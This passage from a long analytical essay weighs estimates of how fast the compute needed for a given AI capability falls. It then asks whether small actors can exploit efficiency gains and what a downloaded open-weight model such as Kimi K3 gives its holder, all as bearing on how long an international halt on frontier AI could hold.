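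Ho and colleagues flagged an even stranger case, in which OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, by their estimate, a fifth of the compute. Annualized, that is a 5¹²-fold reduction in compute, or about 240 million-fold.

Shah's remedy was to report catching up with models like Grok and Llama separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. That is hard to do with public data, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had to leave it out for lack of a compute estimate.

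### Spread, tuning and hidden compute

Shah's broader complaint was that a reliable method would not give such scattered answers. When Scher used only the firmest compute estimates, the yearly rates ran from 1.15× at one level to 19,400× at another. When he included speculative estimates, the rate at one level reached 10¹⁶×. Scher agreed that no particular number deserves much confidence, but argued that the results are still informative because most of the range lies above the 3× he previously believed. That is a fair argument against a rate of 3×, but it gives little support for 60×.

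Newer models may also look better than they are because they have more often been trained on the kinds of question that benchmarks ask, and sometimes on the questions themselves. The index also contained tests of skills, such as operating software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Scher accepted both points. Some evidence suggests that the first effect is small. Ho and colleagues compared scores on benchmarks that AI companies advertise with scores on benchmarks they ignore, and found that models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones. This difference equals two or three months of progress and was not statistically significant. The test could not detect gains from tuning to benchmarks in general.

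The most important objection for a halt is that some compute moves from training to use. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can do better without a larger training run but needs more compute each time it is used. Counting only training compute makes this look like a pure efficiency gain.

As a sanity check, Scher compared two strong Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A common rule estimates training compute as about six operations per active weight per token of training text. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after adding a tenth for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The newer model performed better with an eleventh of the compute, which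 implies that the compute needed falls about 47× a year, close to Scher's headline estimate.

But the newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one wrote 8.5 million. Scher estimates that the newer model's run cost around $38, against $3.40 for the older one. The newer model was eleven times cheaper to train but about eleven times more expensive to run on these tests. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, since a few dollars of extra running cost would not stop anyone intent on mass harm. Shah replied that absolute costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can do, which are the ones worth worrying about. Extra thinking cannot explain everything for this pair, though, because the versions Alibaba published from before post-training were very close in ability.

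Compute is even harder to count for post-training, which most public estimates leave out. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated its V4 Flash model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the new version scored 10 points higher than the April version, which had the same architecture. If the gain came from more post-training, as seems likely, it would appear to need no extra compute in an estimate based on pre-training alone.

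### A forecast and its outcome

Scher offered a test of his view. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on September 29, 2025, had taken an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. What would be the smallest training run to reach 65 points by the same day in 2026? Different rates give very different answers:

| Yearly rate | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) |
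|---|---|
| 3× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| 20× | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 60× | 6 × 10²² |

Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah forecast about 3 × 10²³, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. His central forecast implies a 13-fold fall in a year. After a long argument, their central forecasts differed by less than a factor of two. Shah added that he expected this measure to overstate true catch-up progress.

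The forecast cannot be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the index's tests with harder ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. No model could then reach a score that an open-weight model had passed a year earlier. Artificial Analysis revised the index again in September, weeks before the forecast came due.

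The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough substitute. Epoch AI gives a score of 144 to both DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026. The full name of Qwen 3.5 Flash indicates 35 billion weights, with 3 billion active. There seems to be no published estimate of its training compute. If Alibaba used about as much as it did for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same active size, the run took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be a fivefold reduction from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in five months.

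This result lies inside both Scher's and Shah's intervals and is too uncertain to decide between them. By the six-operations rule, a model of this size would have trained on about 11 trillion tokens under Scher's figure and about 17 trillion under Shah's, both plausible amounts. The 3× trend implies 70 trillion, almost four times what Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B, so 3× a year looks too slow, at least for this capability level.

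The smaller model also matches DeepSeek's model only on overall score, and does worse on the kinds of task that would matter most to someone using it as an agent. In a simulation of running a vending business, DeepSeek's model earned $1,034 and the smaller model earned $463. DeepSeek's model also leads by 1367 to 1238 in a contest where users compare models' code.

In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the revised Intelligence Index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights. The Qwen model is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, but it may not have taken much less compute to train. If all 27 billion of its weights are active, each token of training text takes nine times as much compute as it would for a model with 3 billion active weights.

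### Estimates from 2026

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (February 2026). Counting all training compute, including post-training, he estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is his judgment based on the studies above, and he jokes that it might be different on another day. He thinks the evidence is poor, but that different methods are unlikely to keep finding several-fold gains by coincidence.

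One of Ho's checks compares models trained with similar compute, which avoids having to find two equally capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) and does far better on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Based on how much extra compute usually raises that score, the improvement is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Another check gives reason for caution about the high estimates. At 10× a year, efficiency should have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models are not so different in design. Ho suspects that much of the gap is explained by better training data and by methods that help mainly at large scale.

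Policy papers have started to quote the full range. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60× a year. It takes these figures from existing estimates, including Scher's, and makes no new measurements.

The table compares the estimates. Its last column applies the catch-up formula to an outsider that starts with one-hundredth of the compute it needs and whose compute stays constant.

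| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Range | Years to close a 100× gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median level | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across levels | 1.7 |
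| MIRI, weighted average | Same data | 57× | Same data | 1.1 |
| MIRI, overall view | Judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training compute, judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |

The seven measurements are not independent. Ho worked on four of them, and nearly all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so an error in those estimates would affect most of the table.

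### Which rate to use for a halt

Estimates of catch-up time need a rate and a starting gap measured on the same basis. On the day xAI released Grok 4, a developer able to train with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP had about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, that developer should have needed about four years to catch up. Alibaba matched Grok 4, within the margin of error, sixteen days later with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's training compute was a poor guide to how much its capability required, so most of the hundredfold gap did not reflect a real difference in required compute.

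A planner estimating how long a halt would hold should therefore measure the gap from the known method that reaches the halted capability with the least compute, and then apply a rate of progress for efficient models. Scher's 57× is the wrong rate here because part of it comes from eliminating waste in first attempts, which the gap already excludes. The right rate is unsettled. Ho and colleagues found 9× a year by following the most efficient models, while the two Qwen models give 47× and the models from the second half of 2025 give 1.5×. Ho's 10× is a sensible middle value, and more defensible than the treaty's 3×. An outsider with a tenth of the compute that the most efficient known method requires would match the halted level after about a year at 10×, or two years at 3×.

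All of these rates come from years when the leaders were still developing new models. After a halt, the rates might hold for a while for outsiders trying to match the leaders' last models. For outsiders trying to surpass those models, the relevant figure is the 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, and much of the research behind it took place at the companies a halt would stop.

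## Whether actors with little compute can use the efficiency gains

The catch-up formula applies the same yearly factor *r* to every actor, so it assumes premise 3 of the erosion argument, that actors with little compute can use the savings from better methods. The premise could fail in two ways. A method that saves a lot of compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP may save little in a run of 10²⁰. And once the leaders stop publishing, finding the next good method may take more compute than an outsider has.

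### Improvements that pay off more at scale

The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given result. It is written as a function *f*(*C*), where a model trained with the new method on *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on *C* FLOP. If *f*(10²⁰) is 2, the new method needs only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match the old method at 10²⁰ FLOP.

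An efficiency improvement is scale-invariant if it saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, and scale-dependent if it saves a larger proportion in larger runs. Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume scale-invariance.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption. They began with ablations, which revert one part of a model to an older design and measure how much more compute it then needs. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most single changes made little difference. Reverting the activation function multiplied the compute needed by 1.17, the method of encoding word positions by 1.44, the optimizer by 1.67, and the placement of a normalization step, which modern designs put earlier in each layer, by 1.87.

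The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from adopting the transformer, gives a predicted saving of 21.7× over the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before 2017. The measured saving was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part performs worse inside a modern model than it did alongside other parts from its own era, so testing parts one at a time would overstate each part's contribution.

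They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew as the target loss fell. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Even 4.4 is an easy target, since it is about equivalent to choosing the next token from 80 equally likely ones.

In the fitted curves, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks with compute as *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM. *f*(*C*) therefore grows roughly as *C*^0.28, so the transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. By contrast, a transformer with four of its post-2017 changes undone scaled almost exactly like the modern one.

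The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. A 2020 recommendation, known as Kaplan scaling, gave too much of the compute to model size, and the "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. The correction made little difference in small runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the efficiency gain was about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they give as the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023.

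Extending all the curves to that 2023 budget gives gains of 352× from the switch to transformers, 3.7× from Chinchilla and 2.6× from all the scale-invariant changes, for a total of about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000×, about 6.5 times as large, and better data and untested innovations might explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods would have gained perhaps 20×, less than chips gained over a decade.

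### What models under 30 million parameters can show

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips, and their largest model had 29 million parameters. In that range, the evidence that transformers scale better than LSTMs looks solid. The fits are close, two-layer LSTMs did no better than one-layer ones, and an earlier study of speech models found the same difference.

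The size of the gain at frontier scale is much less certain, because the 2023 figure extends the curves by more than four orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, and the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the total gain would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. It is more certain that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, since they did so in every variant tested. Better tuning might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs.

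Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives weight to the argument for scale dependence but would not rely too heavily on one paper, since the degree of scale dependence might change with scale. Small runs also cannot reveal improvements that matter only in large ones. The clearest example of such an improvement is mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and used a constant 2× gain from the literature. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, scale dependence matters more than Gundlach and colleagues found.

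### Matching a fixed level

Scale dependence does not simply favor actors with more compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that the field had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of its runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and the method behind the threefold estimate would have counted that growth as new progress. But the compute a transformer needs to reach any fixed level of performance would have stayed the same.

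Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers.

An outsider trying to match a halted frontier already has the transformer and knows how to divide its compute between model size and training data. These were the two largest gains of the past decade, and they will not help it again. Its *r* has to come from improvements on current methods, so it may be lower than the 3× rate. The outsider would then take longer to catch up, which favors the halt.

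A new scale-dependent method would save an outsider a lot of compute in reaching the halted level, because the saving grows with the size of the run the old method would have needed, and that run is enormous. Someone aiming at a modest level would save less. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from algorithms, which is true of developers who use all the compute they have to get the best possible model. But an outsider who only wants to reach a fixed high level would also get the large saving, provided the method exists and the outsider knows about it.

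### Compute-dependent advances and DeepSeek-V3

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction using a different method. They reviewed the major improvements of the past decade and sorted them by whether their benefits depend on large amounts of compute. They classed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two memory-saving forms of attention as compute-dependent. (Attention is the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others.) They classed layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, as compute-independent. From the translation experiments in the original 2017 paper, they estimated that the transformer was worth 20× to 50×.

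They also ran experiments on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. Together, the three compute-independent improvements gave a gain of about 3.5×, even in a model with 165 million parameters. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic with less data movement, so its share of the gain must come from saved chip time rather than fewer FLOP. They tested only one compute-dependent change, multi-query attention, which saves memory. It hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This single test is weak evidence, and their case for compute dependence rests mostly on the literature.

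Josephson (2025) guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of all gains to date. He says that nearly all the compute-dependent advances he and his coauthors found are the transformer and its derivatives. The guess therefore depends on a single invention and is little help in predicting how often another like it will appear.

Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained under American export controls. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 2,000 chips for about two months. It used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with the controls. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar or lower ability, took 30.84 million chip-hours on full H100s, eleven times as many. The researchers take this as evidence that hardware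 controls cannot completely stop progress.

The 2.788 million GPU-hours cover only one successful run, not the research that led to it, the earlier models it built on, or the failed attempts. They also don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned, or how much compute others used to train any models whose text ended up in the training data. Some people doubt the figure. The comparison with Llama 3.1-405B also makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because Llama 3.1-405B was reputedly wasteful.

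DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, which suggests the controls did hurt. Josephson points out that the innovations most helpful to DeepSeek were compute-dependent. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore good evidence that an outsider with a few thousand restricted chips can use the efficiency gains, but it is not evidence about whether an outsider with eight chips can.

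### How much compute it takes to find an improvement

Using a known method takes less compute than discovering one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each one. It also records the speed of the hardware where possible. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute to develop because they only rearrange calculations without changing the results.

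Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could still have made under a compute cap. Limiting them to either the compute that trained GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, whose existing chips are probably sufficient.

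The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total and trained each model on a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 running at full speed could repeat all their experiments in about eleven hours. The transformer's advantage was already clear at that scale, so people with little compute can sometimes notice a scale-dependent improvement.

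Barnett's full table makes the result look weaker for small outsiders than the headline does, for three reasons:

- None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap. Seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP.
- Some innovations that used almost no FLOP needed a large cluster to test. One way of splitting training across chips required the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Applying both caps together, with the first at 10²¹ FLOP, would have allowed at most 12 of the 36.
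- Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations. Of the 13 without them, ten took more than 10²² FLOP, so the gaps fall mainly on the most expensive research.

Eight H100s running at full speed would need almost five months to perform 10²³ FLOP, and about a year at the 40% of peak speed typical of large training runs. Several of the 2024 innovations required more than 10²³ FLOP. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations (leaving out the negligible ones) grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is out of reach for individuals and most university laboratories, but Huawei's data center at Horinger has about a hundred times as much.

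Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used. He counted only published successes, leaving out failed experiments, early exploration, and much of the later work that tested whether ideas held up at scale. The innovations may have required less compute than these totals, however, because researchers working under a cap would economize, stop unpromising runs earlier, and perhaps look for different kinds of improvement. The catalogue also omits post-training and anything that closed laboratories kept secret, which may have required quite different amounts of compute.

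DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU hours leaves out research compute, but part of that can be estimated. DeepSeek itself developed five of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and its published experiments on them used a total of 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a seventh of the estimated compute for training a later version of the model. The true research total must be larger, since this counts only published experiments.

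### Whether small experiments are enough

Later work has mostly accepted Barnett's numbers and debated their implications. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But he adds that, according to researchers at the leading companies, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Anyone testing an idea properly would therefore need far more compute and be easier to detect.

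Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that limited compute makes scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as to exploit, because such improvements can look modest in small tests. Researchers tested multi-query attention mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not yet a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Correcting the mistake in Kaplan et al.'s scaling laws took about 10²³ FLOP of experiments.

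Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, disagrees. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies now call small use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to show effects that an independent researcher would never see.

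As Scher acknowledges, it is not publicly known how much a lack of experiments would slow frontier research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a question of whether research talent and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, clever researchers can make up for missing compute, and a shortage of chips hardly matters. If they are complements, each new idea needs a large test, and the shortage limits progress however good the researchers are. The transformer supports the first view, and the 2024 entries in Barnett's table support the second.

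The disagreement affects how strict a halt must be. Forethought argues that if most gains have depended on increasingly large training runs, a cap on their size would hold up better than planners thought, and the case for also restricting research is weaker. Barnett, in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to need some limits on research to maintain a halt for more than a few months. Forethought is persuasive about core algorithms but concedes that its argument is weaker for data and post-training, because nobody has cleanly measured how their benefits change with scale.

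### Where the savings come from

Byrnes divides progress since 2018 into categories, four of which relate to efficiency. He says that he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the essay quickly.

1. Core learning algorithms, such as changes to the network design and the optimizer. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he puts their combined gain at perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
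2. Methods that let models handle long texts without running out of memory. He thinks these are very important but cannot put a number on them.
3. Optimizations for particular hardware, such as FlashAttention. They can be worth 20× against a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its speed.
4. Better data, including material from paid experts and text written by stronger models.

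He also describes a fifth group, including reasoning and human feedback in training, which changes what models can do in ways that efficiency does not measure.

In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter on the first version of the essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than forty, including a newer optimizer called Muon that gives about a 2× gain on its own. One of the study's authors replied that it covers only work up to mid-2023. The commenter also compared three model families that used no distillation, and found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books, which again suggests that data explains the difference. But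 he raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3–5× to 10×, so that figure is uncertain.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and a training run takes three hours on a machine with eight H100s and costs about $73. OpenAI's 2019 run used 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from core algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the split shows only that his account is possible.

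Eight H100s running for three hours at 40% of peak speed perform roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, while training GPT-2 took somewhat more than 10²¹. That is a reduction of perhaps 30× to 50×, or 1.6× to 1.7× a year. An individual can now train a model at GPT-2's level, which only a well-funded laboratory could do in 2019. Efficiency gains have therefore widened access at this scale, but the compute required has fallen much more slowly than 10× a year.

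*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports the emphasis on data. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data raised efficiency 12×, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7×. Together they raised it about 15×, or 1.57× a year, well short of the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

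Patel and Han stress that small runs may understate how much the recipes help. Many innovations in model design prevent large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't have. They also left out synthetic data and data from experts. Progress in the algorithms themselves may also be speeding up. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) saw signs of this in Muon, new forms of attention and reinforcement learning methods that work, although he thinks data explains most of the progress so far.

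### Slow algorithms and fast catch-up

These rates seem hard to reconcile with the catch-up rates measured on real models. The table shows how long an outsider whose compute never grows would take to close a hundredfold gap at each rate.

| Source of the gain | Scale | Yearly factor | Years to close a 100× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipes alone (Patel and Han) | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24× | 21 |
| Core algorithms since 2018 (Byrnes) | Not specified | 1.3× | 18 |
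| Recipes and public data together (Patel and Han) | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 10 |
| All catch-up progress (Epoch AI) | Mostly large models | 10× | 2 |

Part of the difference comes from what each row includes. The catch-up rate includes gains from data that developers commission from experts or generate with stronger models. When a small model learns from a large one's output, usually only the small model's own training compute is counted, so the saving looks like pure efficiency. Catch-up rates also include gains from post-training and from removing waste in the first models to reach each level. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports a 7.5× gain from shared improvements, but a reduction of up to 8,000× in the compute needed for modest levels of capability once methods specific to one developer or one model are included.

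The rows of the table differ in scale and data, so I don't think it shows that large models simply improve faster than small ones.

Ho and colleagues had too few models at different scales to test whether catch-up progress depends on compute, and nobody else seems to have tested it.

Data may be the only source of savings that favors small actors. A small model has little capacity, so careful filtering of its training text helps it a lot, while a very large model may do better on more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but stopped helping as compute grew. Good filtered datasets are also public. Small actors don't have the same advantage with expert data, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

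Many companies could afford a final training run like that of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took an estimated 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. About 250 H100s could perform that much computation in three months at 40% of peak speed. At the H100's launch price, those chips would cost around $8.5 million. A company with that budget, a known recipe and good data could train such a model, though an individual could not. But the $8.5 million excludes the research, data and larger models that Alibaba, a very large company, drew on for the run.

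Premise 3 therefore holds best for outsiders that are fairly large. A national program or a company with thousands of chips can use nearly all known methods and has enough compute to test new ones. For an actor limited to about 10¹⁹ FLOP and public data, the best measured rate is 1.57× a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap takes about a decade to close. Such an actor can do better by training on the answers of stronger models, as long as somebody makes them available.

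## What a downloaded model gives its holder

An outsider with too little compute to train a strong model can download one instead. They can then run the model, adapt it by further training, generate training data with it for another model, or try to build its successor. A release includes nearly everything needed to run the model, but only a small part of what its developer needed to build it.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful case because it came close to the frontier in July 2026 and is very large, with 2.8 trillion weights.

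### What Moonshot published

Moonshot AI introduced K3 on July 16, at first offering it only through the company's own services. It promised the weights by July 27 in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), and published them that day. In Moonshot's tests, K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats the other models in the comparison.

The license restricts one kind of use. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, according to the technology blog Interconnected. The clause protects Moonshot's income and doesn't affect someone who runs K3 privately.

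Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its software, including fast code for the attention step, a library for splitting the model across chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It described how it collected the training data but did not release the data itself, so outsiders cannot repeat the training from scratch, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

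This release is fairly generous, since many developers publish weights with much less explanation. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify the whole system. Even detailed technical reports tend to leave out most failed experiments, from which a rival could learn what not to try.

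### Four uses of the weights

The table gives rough requirements for a model of K3's size. Smaller models need far fewer chips in every row.

| Use | Chips | Data | Skill | What a release usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 8 to 32 for one copy | None | Server administration | Very little |
| Adapting it | Tens to hundreds | A small specialized set | Machine-learning engineering | The developer's own tuning data |
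| Making training data with it | As for running, multiplied by the volume of text | Good questions | Choosing and filtering answers | Very little |
| Building its successor | Thousands for months, plus experiments | Trillions of tokens | An experienced research team | Training data, full training code, failed experiments |

To run K3, a group of chips must together hold all its weights in fast memory. The weights take up about four bits each and total 1.56 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used free program for running models, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which K3 barely fits, or at least sixteen of the earlier B200. The cloud company Hyperstack (2026) ran a full copy on 32 H100s, which are older still, and rents out all 32 for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Buying them at their launch price would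 cost about $1.1 million. Moonshot recommends linking 64 chips or more, because K3 runs more efficiently on large groups.

A mid-sized company can run its own copy of K3. Most individuals cannot, but an individual can rent 32 chips for an afternoon.

The holder can adapt a downloaded model by training it further. This adjusts the weights using new examples, or by trial and error on tasks (reinforcement learning), so that the model gets better at a particular job or loses a habit. Further training requires fewer resources and less technical knowledge than training a new model, according to NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce that reviewed the risks of open weights. Tools for it are now released at the same time as the model. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes two free programs that were ready for K3 on the day its weights came out, one for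 running it and one for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on a model this large is still expensive, because the model has to attempt many tasks while the software updates the weights.

The holder of a downloaded model can train other models on its answers. This is called distillation, and it can transfer a lot of ability to a small model. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on answers from R1, DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Alibaba's original version scored 47%. An 8-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained on answers from a later version of R1 scored 61%, one point above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Part of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which takes more compute per question.

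Anyone can try the same with a closed model by buying its answers, but the developer can notice the pattern and cut off the customer, and it usually hides the model's internal calculations. Someone who has the weights can see those calculations. The company Inferact used K3's internal states to train a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead, so that K3 only has to check the predictions. With the helper, vLLM generated text for a single user at 370 tokens a second on sixteen chips, up from 118.

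K3 can generate teaching examples cheaply, but using it to replace a whole pre-training collection would be expensive. A developer who wanted 100,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each, to train a smaller model in some skill, would need a billion tokens. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, they would cost $15,000. Kimi K2.5 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and buying that much text from K3 would cost $225 million.

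**Building a successor.** K3 activates 104 billion weights per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule Scher used for the Qwen models, which counts six operations per active weight per token. That is roughly 3,000 H100s working for three months at 40% of peak speed, or about a hundred times as many chips as Hyperstack used to run one copy, not counting experiments. The real figure is probably higher, because the amount of training text per active weight in open models has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

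Having K3's weights saves some of the work of building a successor. An outsider could train K3 further, as Moonshot AI did when it built K2.5 on its predecessor, but would still need its own data and chips. K3 could also do some of the engineering. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version handled most of the team's work on speeding up chip code. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI agents can train another model further, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot ran these tests itself, using H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, instead of the H100s used in the official version.

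### Why nobody can take a release back

K3's weights fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection. Every copy is perfect and can be copied again. If Moonshot withdrew the model and the hosting site deleted the files, people who had already downloaded them would still have them. NTIA and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, both conclude that nobody can feasibly reverse a release.

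A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can keep records of its use, fix a fault or shut it down. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Chinese authorities could have done the same to Moonshot's Kimi K3 between July 16 and July 27 with an order to one company, but nobody has been able to since. A government that tests an open model after its release can warn people about it but can't withdraw it.

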